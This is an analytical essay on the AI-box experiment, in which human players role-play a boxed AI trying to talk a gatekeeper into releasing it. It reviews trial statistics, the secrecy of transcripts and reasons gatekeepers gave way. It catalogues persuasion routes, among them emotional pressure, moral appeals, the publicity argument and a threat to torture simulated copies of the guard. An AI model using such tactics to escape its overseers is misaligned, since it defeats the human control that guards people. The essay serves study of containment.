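Apart from Corwin's series, the table contains ten trials with a known outcome, and four of them ended in release. This 40% is not a reliable overall release rate, because Corwin's 26 trials outnumber all the others and his tally is missing. If only one of his trials ended in release, the combined figure would be 5 in 36, or 14%, and if all but one did, it would be 29 in 36, or 81%. A reader of Tuxedage's report recalled a similar series in which everyone but one woman had released the AI, but described this memory as "extremely fallible".

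Gatekeepers who win easily have little to write about, so a tally of published trials would miss some of their wins. One commenter on datawitch's account suspected that people do not report such predictable wins, and mentioned one of their own. Another described beating a friend "with ease" in about 2015. In *I played as AI in AI Box, and it was generally frustrating*, the AI player describes a gatekeeper who answered every proposal with official delays and further questions. The AI obtained hospital databases and permission to release nanobots, but not its freedom. The gatekeeper found the game too uninteresting to write up, so readers heard only the AI player's side. A commenter on that post claimed to be undefeated as a gatekeeper but did not say how many trials they had played.

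The effect of selective reporting is simple to calculate if we know how selective it is:

reported odds of release = true odds × (chance that a release gets reported ÷ chance that a refusal gets reported)

Suppose one gatekeeper in ten releases the AI, and players are nine times as likely to report a release as a refusal. Releases will then make up half of the reported trials. The same result could come from a true release rate of 50% if players were equally likely to report either outcome. Nobody knows the actual reporting ratio, so nobody can work out the true rate from the published trials.

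Releases can be overlooked too. In September 2013 Tuxedage believed that he and Yudkowsky were the only people who had won as the AI, and asked readers to correct him. Corwin's message had apparently been in a public archive for eleven years by then. When Alexei wrote about his own trial that month, he put the number of successful AI players at three. Tuxedage counts three wins and three losses for himself, but his reports from 2013 cover only two of the wins, one of them as gatekeeper. As the AI, he therefore got out in either one of four trials or two of five, depending on which side he played in the unreported win.

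Published percentages therefore vary. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* gives Yudkowsky's success rate as 50%. Stephen, in *AI in a Box Experiment*, writes that gatekeepers held out in about 60% of trials. In Yudkowsky's five trials, gatekeepers released the AI 60% of the time.

Repeated attempts can also make a weak strategy look successful. In 2022 Double tried to make the gatekeeper, DaemonicSigil, give up by threatening a long stream of disgusting text. Double was bluffing, DaemonicSigil calmly acknowledged the threat, and Double eventually conceded. DaemonicSigil guessed that the method would work on 15% of LessWrong users. Double concluded that a player with a mediocre strategy will eventually win by continuing to play, but decided against six more games. With a 15% chance of success in each, six more games would have produced at least one release about 62%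 of the time (1 − 0.85⁶). If Double had then published only the win, readers would not have known about the earlier failures.

Announcing trials in advance, as Yudkowsky's rules page suggests, would expose such failures, and large bets would give skilled players a reason to take part. A commenter on datawitch's account offered to play as gatekeeper and stake at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, with a mutually acceptable referee, and another commenter offered similar odds. At 10 to 1, the AI player makes money on average if the chance of release is more than one in eleven. With a $10,000 stake, a player who had the 75% chance of winning that Tarwedge estimated for pinkgothic would gain an average of $7,250 per trial. Gatekeepers willing to stake this much are more determined than the average person, so a player might decline the bet even if Tarwedge's estimate were right.

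## What a secret demonstration can establish

Announcing a trial in advance and staking $10,000 on it would make the outcome more credible, but outsiders still would not know what the players said. Yudkowsky considers that secrecy part of the point of the experiment, while his critics think it removes most of the evidential value.

### The reasons for secrecy

In the written rules, Yudkowsky gives two reasons for the secrecy. The first is that the players can use trickery, or be as obstinate as they like, without worrying about embarrassment afterwards. The second is that if sceptics don't know what persuaded the gatekeeper, "they can't argue themselves into believing it wouldn't happen to them". If the account in *Shut up and do the impossible!* is right, he set this condition before the first trial, so he did not add it later to hide a disappointing transcript.

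The worry about the audience is reasonable. People tend to find an outcome obvious once they know it, which is called hindsight bias. Someone reading a transcript already knows how it ends, gets through it in a few minutes, and sees arguments that the AI player chose for somebody else. A commenter on Tuxedage's report of his win over SoundLogic argued that readers who would have resisted the published tactic think they could beat the AI player, forgetting that the player might have tried a different tactic on them.

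Some methods may also work only on people who have not heard of them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay signed up to play the AI, devised such a method, and wrote that anyone who learned of it could correctly reply that it would never work. The commenter then played and lost, so there is no evidence that this method works on anyone.

Privacy affects the gatekeeper's behaviour too. The gatekeeper in the 2024 trial, datawitch, thought the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. A reader of datawitch's account added that a gatekeeper who expected publication would have a large incentive to hold out, to avoid becoming known as the person who let the AI out.

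A transcript might mislead people for these reasons, but withholding it does not inform them. A sceptic who hears only that the gatekeeper released the AI can no longer dismiss the argument as weak, but still does not know whether it was strong.

### How readers reacted to a published session

pinkgothic's release by Tarwedge offers a small test of Yudkowsky's prediction about readers. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, published the logs because it seemed time for somebody to give a full account of a success, and because people might learn to resist the approach or at least notice that they could not. pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would disapprove, but found out by writing to him that this was a misreading.

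The highest-rated comment contains the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted, that the commenter would "never do what the Gatekeeper did here". But the commenter still found the session very convincing, reasoning that somebody else would release such an AI. Another reader thought it went a long way towards showing that a sane person of average intelligence would probably let an AI out. A third still could not believe the result but accepted that it seemed real, which they had not accepted about the secret trials. A fourth wrote that publishing logs did much more to make an escape plausible than refusing to say what happened, and suspected that Yudkowsky enjoyed seeming mysterious.

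Four comments on a site where many people already worry about AI are weak evidence about readers in general. They do show that the same person can say "I would never do that" and "this convinces me". A reader can accept that some gatekeepers can be persuaded and still believe they would resist. But Yudkowsky wanted each sceptic to doubt their own resistance, and a transcript of somebody else's defeat may be a poor way to achieve this.

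### What secrecy hides

Critics often suspect fraud. Defenders reasonably answer that several people have now reported releases, and that a conspiracy among all of them is unlikely. When one LessWrong commenter made this point, another replied that an honest experiment can still be a bad one. Secrecy hides design flaws as well as fakery, and critics can't reasonably be expected to name every possible flaw and ask about each. People also disagree about what counts as a flaw, so the players' assurance that there was none may not settle much.

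pinkgothic's session shows how easily this can happen. Few critics would have thought to ask whether the players had agreed on a backstory that vouched for the AI's builders, or whether the release came two minutes after the announced deadline. Outsiders know about both because they can read the log. Under the usual secrecy rule they would have heard only that Tarwedge released the AI. pinkgothic was not hiding anything, and had not thought twice about the backstory because a few earlier trials with published logs had used something similar. The same flaw may therefore be present in other trials whose logs nobody has seen.

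Secrecy can also protect players who bend the rules. A commenter on *Shut up and do the impossible!* described an argument about the real world that might persuade a gatekeeper to agree to release the AI, and noted that nobody else would find out if the contest was private. Russell Wallace had vouched that Yudkowsky used no cheap tricks, but another commenter asked what Wallace would count as one. Without a transcript, outsiders have to guess what standard both players had in mind.

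A commenter on the essay wrote that secret protocols are anathema to science, then corrected himself, noting that the protocol was public and only the data were secret. Later players could therefore copy the setup but not what Yudkowsky did within it.

Another objection is that secrecy makes the trials less realistic. An organisation that boxed a dangerous AI would probably train its guards on transcripts of earlier attempts, but most gatekeepers in the trials had no transcripts to study. Another LessWrong user doubted that reading a few transcripts would protect anyone, and suggested requiring guards to play the AI several times first. Either kind of preparation might make a real guard harder to persuade than the gatekeepers in the trials so far.

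### The trials as testimony

Without a transcript, outsiders have to rely on the players' word, which is not unusual. In *Testimony*, Gelfert (2018) quotes the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume as saying that no kind of reasoning is more common or more useful than reasoning from what other people report. Philosophers mostly argue about when and how we can learn from such reports. Hume's essay "Of Miracles" is the classic source for the reasons to hesitate: the witnesses contradict each other, are few, are of doubtful character, or have an interest in what they affirm.

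By these standards, the reports of Yudkowsky's releases do fairly well on agreement, since in each case the gatekeeper confirmed what he said. They do worse on the number of witnesses, since each trial has only two. The witnesses' interest is harder to judge. Yudkowsky suggests in his rules that the gatekeeper should announce a release, with a digital signature if possible, and that the AI player should announce a refusal. The player embarrassed by the result then reports it, which normally makes a statement more believable. But this safeguard is weak if the gatekeeper wants the public to believe in the release, because a digital signature proves who sent the message but not the sender's motive.

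Philosophers disagree about how much support a report needs before we may believe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, who trace their view to Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable. Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that we may believe people unless we have reason to doubt them. Reductionism seems too strict for a traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel and believes the answer, while non-reductionism seems too lax for someone who believes an anonymous blogger on a random website.

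One objection the encyclopedia raises against a form of reductionism is more useful here, namely that testimony is not equally reliable on every subject. Your friends are probably right about what music they like but may be much less reliable about politics. Similarly, a gatekeeper is a good witness to having agreed to a release but a less reliable one to why they agreed. No gatekeeper has observed whether the same thing would have moved a guard at a real facility. Either camp could therefore accept the announced outcomes without accepting the conclusions people draw from them.

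Several reports are stronger than one if they are independent. A blog post, exapologist's *and one that, as John Earman has noted, has been around* (2011), quotes the philosopher Richard Swinburne on a calculation by the nineteenth-century mathematician Charles Babbage. If *m* people have died and none has come back, a rule of Laplace's gives a probability of 1/(*m* + 2) that the next person to die will be resurrected, or about one in a trillion when *m* is a trillion. Babbage showed that eleven independent witnesses who each tell the truth 99 times in 100 would be enough to make the resurrection probable.

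Likelihood ratios show why. A witness of this kind is 99 times as likely to report a resurrection if it happened as if it did not (0.99 ÷ 0.01), so each independent witness multiplies the odds by 99. Seven would multiply them by 99⁷, or about 93 trillion, which outweighs the starting odds of one to a trillion. But if ten of the eleven witnesses are only repeating what the first one told them, all eleven together multiply the odds by just 99, and the probability of a resurrection is still about one in ten billion.

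Swinburne was reviewing *Hume's Abject Failure*, in which the philosopher of science John Earman attacked Hume's essay. *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability* (Vanderburgh 2005) defends Hume and opens with Aristotle's advice to look for only as much precision as the subject allows. That advice also applies to AI-box trials, where nobody can measure the probabilities involved. Made-up values can still help identify which unknown matters most.

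### A worked example

Take the claim that a skilled human can move a committed gatekeeper, and suppose that a reader gives it a probability of 0.2 before hearing of any trial. Suppose also that, if the claim is true, a trial has a 0.5 chance of producing a reported release. The reader needs one more number, *r*, the probability of a reported release if the claim is false. The players might have bent a rule, for instance, or the gatekeeper might never have been committed. After one report, the probability that the claim is true is

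(0.2 × 0.5) ÷ (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *r*)

If *r* is 0.1, the result is 0.56. If *r* is 0.3, it is 0.29, and if *r* is 0.5, it is 0.2, the same as before the report. Three readers who disagreed only about *r* could therefore hear the same announcement and react differently. One would think the claim more likely than not, another would think it somewhat more likely than before, and the third would not change their mind.

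A transcript would help readers estimate *r*, because they could look for signs that the gatekeeper had given in too easily or for a reason outside the story. Without one, they have to guess, and the more they already trust the players, the lower their guesses will tend to be.

More secret trials help less than one might expect. If readers knew that *r* was 0.3 and the trials were independent, three reported releases in a row would raise the probability to 0.54. But they do not know *r*, and whatever it is, it is probably similar from trial to trial, since many of the players come from the same community and use similar rules. Suppose that *r* is equally likely to be 0.1 in every trial or 0.5 in every trial. The average is still 0.3, so one report again gives 0.29. If the claim is false, the probability of three releases in three trials is

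½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.5³ = 0.063

If the claim is true, the probability of the evidence is 0.5³ = 0.125. The likelihood ratio is about 2, and the probability that the claim is true rises only to 0.33.

In this example, no number of further releases could raise the probability above one third, because a run of releases is also evidence that the hidden route is common. A single transcript showing *r* to be 0.1 would raise it to 0.56.

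### Secret methods with results that outsiders can check

A demonstration can be convincing even if the method stays secret. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, and Antonio Maria Fior each set the other thirty problems in a public contest. Tartaglia had discovered how to solve a type of cubic equation and kept the method secret. He solved all of Fior's problems. Spectators could check his answers without knowing the method. For example, anyone can confirm that *x* = 2 solves *x*³ + 6*x* = 20, because 8 + 12 is 20. Fior had chosen the problems and wanted to win, so Tartaglia could hardly have arranged the result with him.

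Cryptographers went further in the 1980s with zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove that they know a secret without revealing anything about it. The standard illustration is a ring-shaped cave with a locked door at the far end. The prover, who claims to have the key, enters by the left or right passage while the checker isn't looking. The checker then names the passage the prover must come out by. A prover with the key can always do this, but one without it can do so only if they happened to enter by that passage, which has a one-in-two chance. The chance of a bluffer passing twenty rounds in a row is less than one in a million.

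But somebody who later watches a film of those twenty rounds should not be convinced, because the prover and the checker could have agreed on the order of the calls beforehand. The checker knows the calls were random, but the viewer has to take the checker's word for it. An AI-box gatekeeper is in a similar position to the checker, and may have good reason to leave the conversation more worried than before. The public sees only the result, so it has even less evidence than the viewer of the film. In a zero-knowledge proof, outsiders can solve this problem by making the calls themselves or taking them from a random source that neither party controls. The nearest equivalent for the AI box is for a sceptic to play as gatekeeper.

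Stage mind-reading is a closer parallel to the published outcomes. A performer announces the word a volunteer is thinking of, and the volunteer confirms it. The volunteer may be a confederate, may have spoken to the performer beforehand, or may be playing along to avoid spoiling the show. Even an honest volunteer may not know how the performer did it. Whether a solution to a cubic equation is correct doesn't depend on how Tartaglia found it, but a volunteer may confirm a word, or a gatekeeper may agree to a release, for many different reasons.

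### Between full secrecy and full publication

Hal Finney proposed questioning the gatekeeper in public before the trial, which would leave the conversation itself private. Outsiders could also suggest further reasons for keeping the AI in the box, and everyone could read the public exchange afterwards. This would lower *r* by screening out people who had said they were committed without having thought about it. It would also make the AI player's task harder, because the gatekeeper would go in with better arguments and a public position to defend. A release would then be more impressive than any on record.

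Later players adopted part of the idea. Before their session, pinkgothic asked Tarwedge a set of Tuxedage's questions, including why he wanted to play and how likely he thought he was to lose, and later published the answers. But in this version the AI player asks the questions, and no sceptic can press the gatekeeper on a vague answer. Public questioning also doesn't show what happens during the trial.

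The players could seal the transcript by depositing it with a third party or publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the text. If they released the transcript years later, readers could check that nobody had edited it in the meantime. Until then, readers would know no more than they do now. The transcript would also have to cover every channel the players used. A record of pinkgothic and Tarwedge's main conversation would have missed the remarks they exchanged outside the story in a separate private window, which they also published.

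Players can also decide after the trial whether to publish. pinkgothic's logs include assurances that pinkgothic would not publish them, but the two players later changed their minds. So they had spoken with the expectation of privacy that datawitch thought important, and the public still got most of the text. But players will probably agree to publish only the conversations they can bear to have others read. Tuxedage turned down a reader who offered an extra $100 for the full dialogue of a win, and said it would take a truly absurd amount of money to change his mind. Another reader suspected that Tuxedage was embarrassed by how weak the winning argument looked in retrospect.

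When a trial's log stays secret, the only remedy players have used is to let someone read it in confidence. The word of the user who read the SoundLogic log makes fraud and open rule-breaking less likely, but outsiders still cannot tell whether SoundLogic gave way for a reason that would also have moved a real guard. A commenter on datawitch's account proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper, or whether the gatekeeper had given way to spread the word about AI safety. The answers, which could be as short as "true", "false" or "in between", would bear directly on *r*, although a fixed list would again cover only the flaws somebody had already thought of.

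The colleague who reviewed pinkgothic's session had no such checklist, and she reported the problem with the backstory, which pinkgothic had missed. Sceptics would learn more from a reader like her than from a checklist, especially if they could choose the reader and the reader could describe any flaw in general terms. But the players would then have to show an embarrassing conversation to someone they had not picked, and some might refuse.

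## Rival explanations of why gatekeepers agreed

Almost nobody outside the trials has read the conversations, so people have had to guess why gatekeepers agreed to release the AI. Some suggest that the AI player had a good argument, wore the gatekeeper down, or persuaded the gatekeeper that a release would usefully alarm the public. Others suggest that too little was at stake, that the gatekeepers were unusually open to strange arguments, that the rules kept them in the conversation, or that the players cheated. Several of these explanations could be true of the same trial. The differences matter because a guard at a real facility might also give way to a good argument, but would be very unlikely to release a dangerous AI to alarm the public.

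### A convincing argument inside the story

The gatekeeper may have heard a good in-role reason, meaning one that justifies releasing the AI within the fiction. In that case, even committed sceptics should sometimes agree, and a larger stake should change the outcome only if the money outweighs the argument. The gatekeeper should also still agree with the decision the next day.

The best evidence for this explanation is the session in which Tarwedge released the AI. As pinkgothic understood him afterwards, Tarwedge felt that he had run out of arguments for keeping the AI confined, or could no longer return to them. A moral appeal about the cruelty of confinement had moved him. People at a LessWrong gathering in Berlin told pinkgothic that this appeal would not sway a pure consequentialist, someone who judges actions only by their results. pinkgothic agreed, but thought it would work on many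 other people, even though pinkgothic had not presented it well. A real AI could make the same appeal more forcefully, because its guard could not dismiss the suffering as fiction.

Offering the gatekeeper a bargain should work less well. A reader of Tuxedage's report on his win over SoundLogic pointed out that neither side has any incentive to keep a promise. The gatekeeper can accept a cure for cancer and still refuse to release the AI, and the AI can do what it likes once it is free, so the two should end in a standoff. A real guard could have the cure tested, but in a trial the AI player decides whether it works. An argument that depends on invented facts may therefore succeed in a trial and fail in a laboratory.

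Gatekeepers' later statements are evidence against the explanation that a general argument against boxing persuaded them. SoundLogic stopped endorsing the release after some thought. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in his third trial still favours boxing where it makes sense, and infers that Yudkowsky has no argument against it that convinces everyone. But he may have heard a good argument for releasing the particular AI in that trial's story, just as someone who believes in prisons can conclude that one prisoner is innocent.

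### Emotional pressure and personal knowledge

Tuxedage describes his approach in general terms as "emotional trickery". He does not believe any easy trigger works on everyone, but he thinks an individual may have one that is hard to find, and he expects good novelists to be better than most people at finding it. He saved one tactic for late in a session because it depended on the gatekeeper losing their sense of reality. SoundLogic said another method would have worked if Tuxedage had done it right, and would have left SoundLogic seriously upset with him for a long time.

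If gatekeepers agree mainly because of pressure, the stated argument may hardly matter. One LessWrong user suggested that a skilled player pushes the gatekeeper out of their comfort zone for hours, until any argument that lets the gatekeeper save face is enough. This would explain why people who think about the problem calmly cannot imagine what was said. If this explanation is right, releases should come late in long conversations, AI players who know the gatekeeper should do better, and gatekeepers should often regret the decision. A large stake should help a gatekeeper resist, but only while the gatekeeper still has it in mind.

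The known releases did come late, and SoundLogic did change their mind. datawitch, who lived with the AI player, reported exhaustion but no regret. The gatekeeper who beat Tuxedage in January 2013 had treated the trial as a battle of wits, and wrote that Tuxedage had exploited a weakness they knew well but had never expected to matter.

The evidence that personal knowledge mattered is weaker. pinkgothic had prepared some personal information about Tarwedge for an emergency, but never used it and thinks it would have backfired. The two had role-played together for years, though, so familiarity may have helped in other ways.

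Some readers doubt that text can have such an effect. One, commenting on Tuxedage's two losses, could not imagine such a game producing stronger feelings than a sad film, and was inclined to think the players had made it all up. Another commenter replied that people cry over novels they know are fictional and fall in love over text.

A real AI could apply pressure for much longer than a human player. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, datawitch compares the four-hour trial with working as a gatekeeper for eight hours every day. It would be easier to keep personal details about the gatekeepers from a real AI, since its builders could rotate the guards and tell it nothing about them.

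### Releasing the AI as a warning

The most debated guess is that the AI player gave an out-of-role reason, one that applies to the person playing the gatekeeper rather than to the character. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay proposed it. In this version, the AI player first explains how badly AI could go wrong, then points out that future AI developers will hear about the result without knowing what produced it, so a reported release would push them to take safety seriously. Another commenter, who had long wondered what it would take to persuade them, replied that this argument probably would.

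People disagreed about whether the rules allow this. Yudkowsky forbids the AI player to offer "any real-world considerations", which seems to rule it out. The reader who had conceded took the phrase to mean tangible benefits for the gatekeeper. They argued that the effect on public opinion was different because the AI player had not arranged it, and that the rules let the gatekeeper step out of character. Yudkowsky's examples, a payment and a gang of thugs, fit this narrower reading. But he excludes them because they are "not what's being tested", and the same is true of an appeal to the publicity value of a game. The gatekeeper has the final say in any dispute about the rules, so a gatekeeper who accepted the argument could also rule that it was allowed.

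Its defenders also said that the experiment tests whether a clever enough mind could find an argument the gatekeeper had not anticipated, and that this is such an argument. They have a point, because a gatekeeper who was certain of refusing and then agreed for this reason has shown that such certainty is unreliable. But even the reader who conceded could not see how a real boxed AI would use the argument. In a trial, agreeing costs a few dollars and might do some good, whereas a guard who released a real AI as a warning would cause the disaster he was warning about.

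The argument should work best on people who already worry about AI and doubt that boxing is safe. Yudkowsky's first opponents were supposed to believe in boxing, and one commenter noted that such people would not want the public to lose faith in it. The AI player would first have to convince them that boxing fails, and if Yudkowsky had a good argument for that, he could have published it. The commenter allowed that he might have had an argument that was persuasive but wrong. The rules permit an AI player to use such an argument, but Yudkowsky's ethics would not let him publish it as himself. The commenter thought this explanation too clever to fit Yudkowsky's statement that he had used no special trick.

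If this explanation is right, a gatekeeper who thinks that a reported release does as much good as a $100 donation should give up $10 for it, but not $5,000. One reader therefore found the theory more likely after learning that Yudkowsky had lost some trials. Alexei's trial against Tuxedage is evidence against the theory. Alexei already expected a real AI to get past him, and his extra payment would have gone to MIRI, so a release should have appealed to him, but he refused. pinkgothic's detailed account of the session with Tarwedge also includes no such appeal, so at least one gatekeeper seems to have let the AI out without one.

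Yudkowsky has denied that he broke the spirit of the experiment. He probably meant to rule out the publicity argument too, but readers who consider that argument legitimate may wonder whether his denial covers it. One LessWrong commenter, who suspected that this argument was used, added that he would say the same in either case.

### Small stakes and curiosity

Gatekeepers may also have agreed because they had little reason not to. Ten dollars is not much to lose, a release makes a better story than a refusal, and participants often help an experiment succeed. If this explains the releases, they should disappear once gatekeepers stand to lose a lot of money or their reputation.

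Yudkowsky's third gatekeeper supports this, since he had resolved to ignore the thousands of dollars apparently at stake. He expects a gatekeeper who cares about winning, whether for money or status, to hold out. Tarwedge and datawitch released the AI with no money at stake, which also fits. But datawitch claims to have played to win, and the two people who each paid Tuxedage $300 to find out how anyone could lose both refused to release the AI. Curiosity may matter mostly because it keeps people in the conversation. One LessWrong user expected that if they ever lost, it would be because they wanted to see what the AI player would come up with next.

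Some outsiders thought $10 was enough incentive to keep the AI in the box, which made the releases harder for them to explain. *Shut up and do the impossible!* quotes members of the Something Awful forums who could not see why anyone would take the AI player seriously when they could get $10.

Another LessWrong user told the third gatekeeper that he had not taken the game seriously, since someone guarding a potentially dangerous AI should have felt that a great deal was at stake. Someone else replied that a bet makes a trial less realistic, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when releasing the AI would be best for the imagined world. On this view, the fairest trial involves no money, provided the gatekeeper can really imagine being the guard. The third gatekeeper agreed that the stakes with a real AI would be far higher, but said the guard would have more to gain as well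 as more to lose. If small stakes explain the releases, the trials are little help in predicting how a guard would act if he feared a catastrophe, or if the AI could actually reward him.

### A community that takes strange arguments seriously

Many gatekeepers came from LessWrong or from the mailing lists where Yudkowsky wrote before LessWrong existed. A reader of Tuxedage's report wondered whether people in this community release the AI because they are "too capable of taking arguments seriously", a problem less common in the general population and even among AI researchers. Another reader mentioned that two-year-olds can refuse to eat their vegetables even though their parents are far more intelligent.

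A third reader described how this might work. To decide properly, a gatekeeper would have to add up every possible consequence of releasing the AI and of confining it, each multiplied by its probability, but the AI player mentions only the benefits of release and the dangers of confinement. A gatekeeper used to such calculations adds up only those items and gets the wrong answer, while someone without the habit ignores the exercise. Someone replied that ordinary people have weak points of their own, such as the feeling that it is unchristian or illiberal to imprison an innocent being.

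Readers have also proposed more exotic arguments, such as acausal trade, in which two parties who cannot communicate each do what the other would want because they predict that the other will do the same. A LessWrong commenter suspected that something like this had persuaded the third gatekeeper, and that the gatekeepers who refused had not understood or trusted it. Another user, discussing a related argument, objected that Yudkowsky's trials all took place before the relevant theories were public in enough detail for that argument to make sense.

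Another candidate is a threat that Stuart Armstrong described in *The AI in a box boxes you*, a 2010 post on LessWrong. The imagined AI says that it will create several million conscious copies of its guard, put each in exactly the guard's situation, and torture those who refuse to release it. It then asks how certain the guard is of being outside the box. If there are *n* copies and one original, and the guard thinks it equally likely that he is any of them, his chance of being the original is

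1 ÷ (*n* + 1)

With a million copies, the gatekeeper's chance of being the original is about one in a million. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this way of counting for a villain who learns that somebody has duplicated him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that the villain should surrender.

Yudkowsky replied to Armstrong that he always presses the reset button in such situations, so an AI that knew him well enough to copy him would also know that the threat was pointless. Other readers doubted that an AI could copy a person it knew only through a text terminal, or said that the threat proved the AI hostile and was a reason to destroy it. Armstrong posted this thought experiment after Yudkowsky's five trials, and no player in the trials described here has reported winning with such a threat. The threat should also be weaker in a trial, because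 the gatekeeper knows that the AI player cannot copy anybody.

Membership of the community does not fully explain who released the AI. Tuxedage had counted on Alexei's strong feelings about friendly AI and his inability to compartmentalize his beliefs, but lost to him. Tarwedge, who did release the AI, came to the game through online role-play with pinkgothic. One reader also half-remembered a series in which all the gatekeepers but one released the AI. The reader thought that they had probably all been outsiders, and that the woman who refused had cut the discussion short because she considered AI research immoral. Another reader traced the memory to a mailing-list message from July 2002, apparently Corwin's. If the memory is accurate, outsiders release the AI too. A facility could try to choose guards who are unmoved by clever arguments, but the people who understand an advanced AI well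 enough to question it may be more like the other gatekeepers than like the woman who refused.

### Rules that keep the gatekeeper talking

The written rules may themselves cause releases by preventing gatekeepers from ending or pausing a difficult conversation as they normally would. One LessWrong user wrote that they would respond to a plausible argument from a real AI by sleeping on it and asking other smart people, which a trial does not allow. Another half-jokingly imagined a gatekeeper releasing the AI just to make it stop talking. If the rules are responsible, most releases should happen before the minimum time is up, and they should become rare when gatekeepers are free to leave.

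The three releases of known length do not fit this explanation, since all of them came after the minimum time. The first two gatekeepers played before the written rules existed. They released the AI even though nothing they had agreed to stopped them from typing "No" every few minutes while reading other web pages, as one member of Something Awful proposed.

The rules may still partly explain why gatekeepers agreed, because they make people listen long enough to become interested. Tuxedage writes that near the end of the five-hour trial, he baited the anonymous gatekeeper with statements that the gatekeeper would be unable to walk away from. A real facility could reduce this danger with short shifts and compulsory delays, but it could not eliminate it, because somebody has to listen to the AI for it to be useful.

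### Collusion or invention

Many outsiders suspected that the players had agreed on the result or made it up. *AI in a box*, a post on the forum Felicifia about the first two trials, says that Yudkowsky probably kept to the rules, but mentions a friend of the writer who was very sceptical because Yudkowsky refused to show his methods. A member of Something Awful concluded that either somebody had faked the tests or Yudkowsky was "some kind of evil genius".

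Yudkowsky's denial does not help much, since a cheat would deny it too. His third gatekeeper gave a better answer, asking why Yudkowsky would have played two more trials for large sums and lost them if he had been winning by collusion. Yudkowsky must have believed that he could win. The losses are strong evidence against the whole series having been staged, because colluding players would have produced releases. Deliberate losses might have made the wins more credible, but then Yudkowsky would have had a reason to publicise the losses sooner.

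The lost trials are weaker evidence about any single earlier release. Yudkowsky could have won honestly against a gatekeeper who was not trying very hard, then overestimated his chances against others. The third gatekeeper suspects something like this, telling Yudkowsky that he "got overconfident" after their trial. One early release could also have been staged even if the later trials were not, though nothing on record suggests this.

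A reader of datawitch's account suggested a milder version, in which the AI player might persuade the gatekeeper during the conversation to pretend that a release took place, either for a bribe or to help the cause of AI safety. The bribe could be small, since it would buy only a false report. Such a release would show that people will lie for a modest reward, but not that they would free a real AI. Outside readers have checked SoundLogic's log and can read most of Tarwedge's, so the suspicion applies mainly to trials whose logs no outsider has seen, including all of Yudkowsky's.

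### What would separate the explanations

| Explanation | Who should release the AI | Effect of a larger stake | What the gatekeeper should think later | Would it carry over to a real AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing in-role argument | Anyone who follows it, including sceptics | Small | The release was right | Yes, unless it depends on invented facts |
| Pressure and personal knowledge | People in long conversations, especially with someone who knows them | Fewer releases | The release was often a mistake | Pressure yes, knowledge only if the AI can get it |
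| Warning the public | People who fear AI and doubt boxing | Releases stop when the cost exceeds the value of the publicity | The report did some good | No |
| Small stakes and curiosity | Curious people with little to lose | Releases stop | Boxing is as good or bad an idea as before | Only in part |
| Unusual openness to arguments | Members of the community more than outsiders | Small | The reasoning was sound, or contained a subtle error | If the guards are similar people |
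| Rules that force engagement | Anyone who cannot leave | Fewer releases | Leaving would have prevented it | In part, since shifts and delays would help |
| Collusion or invention | Friends and allies of the AI player | None if the payment is fake | Whatever the players agreed to say | No |

Pressure combined with small stakes fits the later releases best. It explains their timing, SoundLogic's change of mind, and why people who had paid to play were harder to persuade. It may not explain Yudkowsky's releases, about which outsiders know much less.

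Asking gatekeepers to confirm a release the next morning, before it counts, would be more informative than raising the stake, since most of the explanations predict fewer releases at a higher stake. Gatekeepers persuaded by a good argument should confirm more often than those who gave in to pressure. To test the publicity argument, organisers could promise half the gatekeepers, chosen at random, to keep their result private for ten years. If gatekeepers agree to a release because they want to warn the public, most releases should come from the other half. Pairing some gatekeepers with strangers and others with friends would test whether knowing the gatekeeper personally helps the AI player, and recruiting people who have never heard of LessWrong would test the community's influence. Letting half the gatekeepers leave whenever they like would show how much the requirement to stay matters.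 In all these trials, an independent reader could check the logs for collusion.

Such comparisons need more trials than anyone has run. Suppose a change in the rules cut the release rate from 50% to 20%, which is a large effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the organisers would need about 39 trials under each set of rules, or 78 in total. That is nearly twice the number of trials listed here, including Corwin's 26.

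## Role-play as a method of finding out how people behave

When Anders Sandberg suggested running the AI box with his gaming group in July 2002, Yudkowsky asked him to label any result as role-play, because a test, unlike a game, doesn't have to give both sides a fair chance. Sandberg replied the next day that good role-play doesn't need winners. In his current game, one player had just started playing Dick Cheney, then US vice-president, whose aims had nothing to do with those of the other characters. Sandberg wanted to see what happened when these aims conflicted, and thought people should approach the AI box with the same curiosity.

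Sandberg also knew how role-play can stop being informative. His game included a posthuman with unlimited powers, which frightened the players but was not much use for planning. In an AI-box scenario, he would let the AI only exchange information. It could offer the humans code, but they could examine it for years before running it. The AI player could not announce that the AI's voice had triggered the right neurons in a guard's brain.

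Yudkowsky's own trials look like tests by his standard, since two of his gatekeepers refused to the end and he accepted the result. Later trials were more like games. Tuxedage and Alexei each changed the rules in ways that helped their own side, and Tarwedge continued past the announced deadline, which makes more sense in a story than in a test.

Even in the strictest trial, both players know that no AI will escape. Psychologists have studied how knowing that a situation isn't real affects what people do.

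### What people will do for an experiment

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) compares two groups of people who were asked to do five push-ups. Those who had first agreed to do a favour tended to ask "Why?", while those who had agreed to take part in a brief experiment typically asked "Where?" Martin Orne, a hypnosis researcher, wanted to know whether hypnosis gives a hypnotist unusual control over people, so he needed a task that people who were awake would refuse.

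Orne had trouble finding such a task. His team gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet, took away their watches and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours the experimenter gave up. The team then told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they still tended to continue for several hours. Participants later explained that they had taken the work for an endurance test or something similar. These were informal pilot studies with three or four people in each group, but they convinced Orne that participants want to be "good subjects" who help the study succeed.

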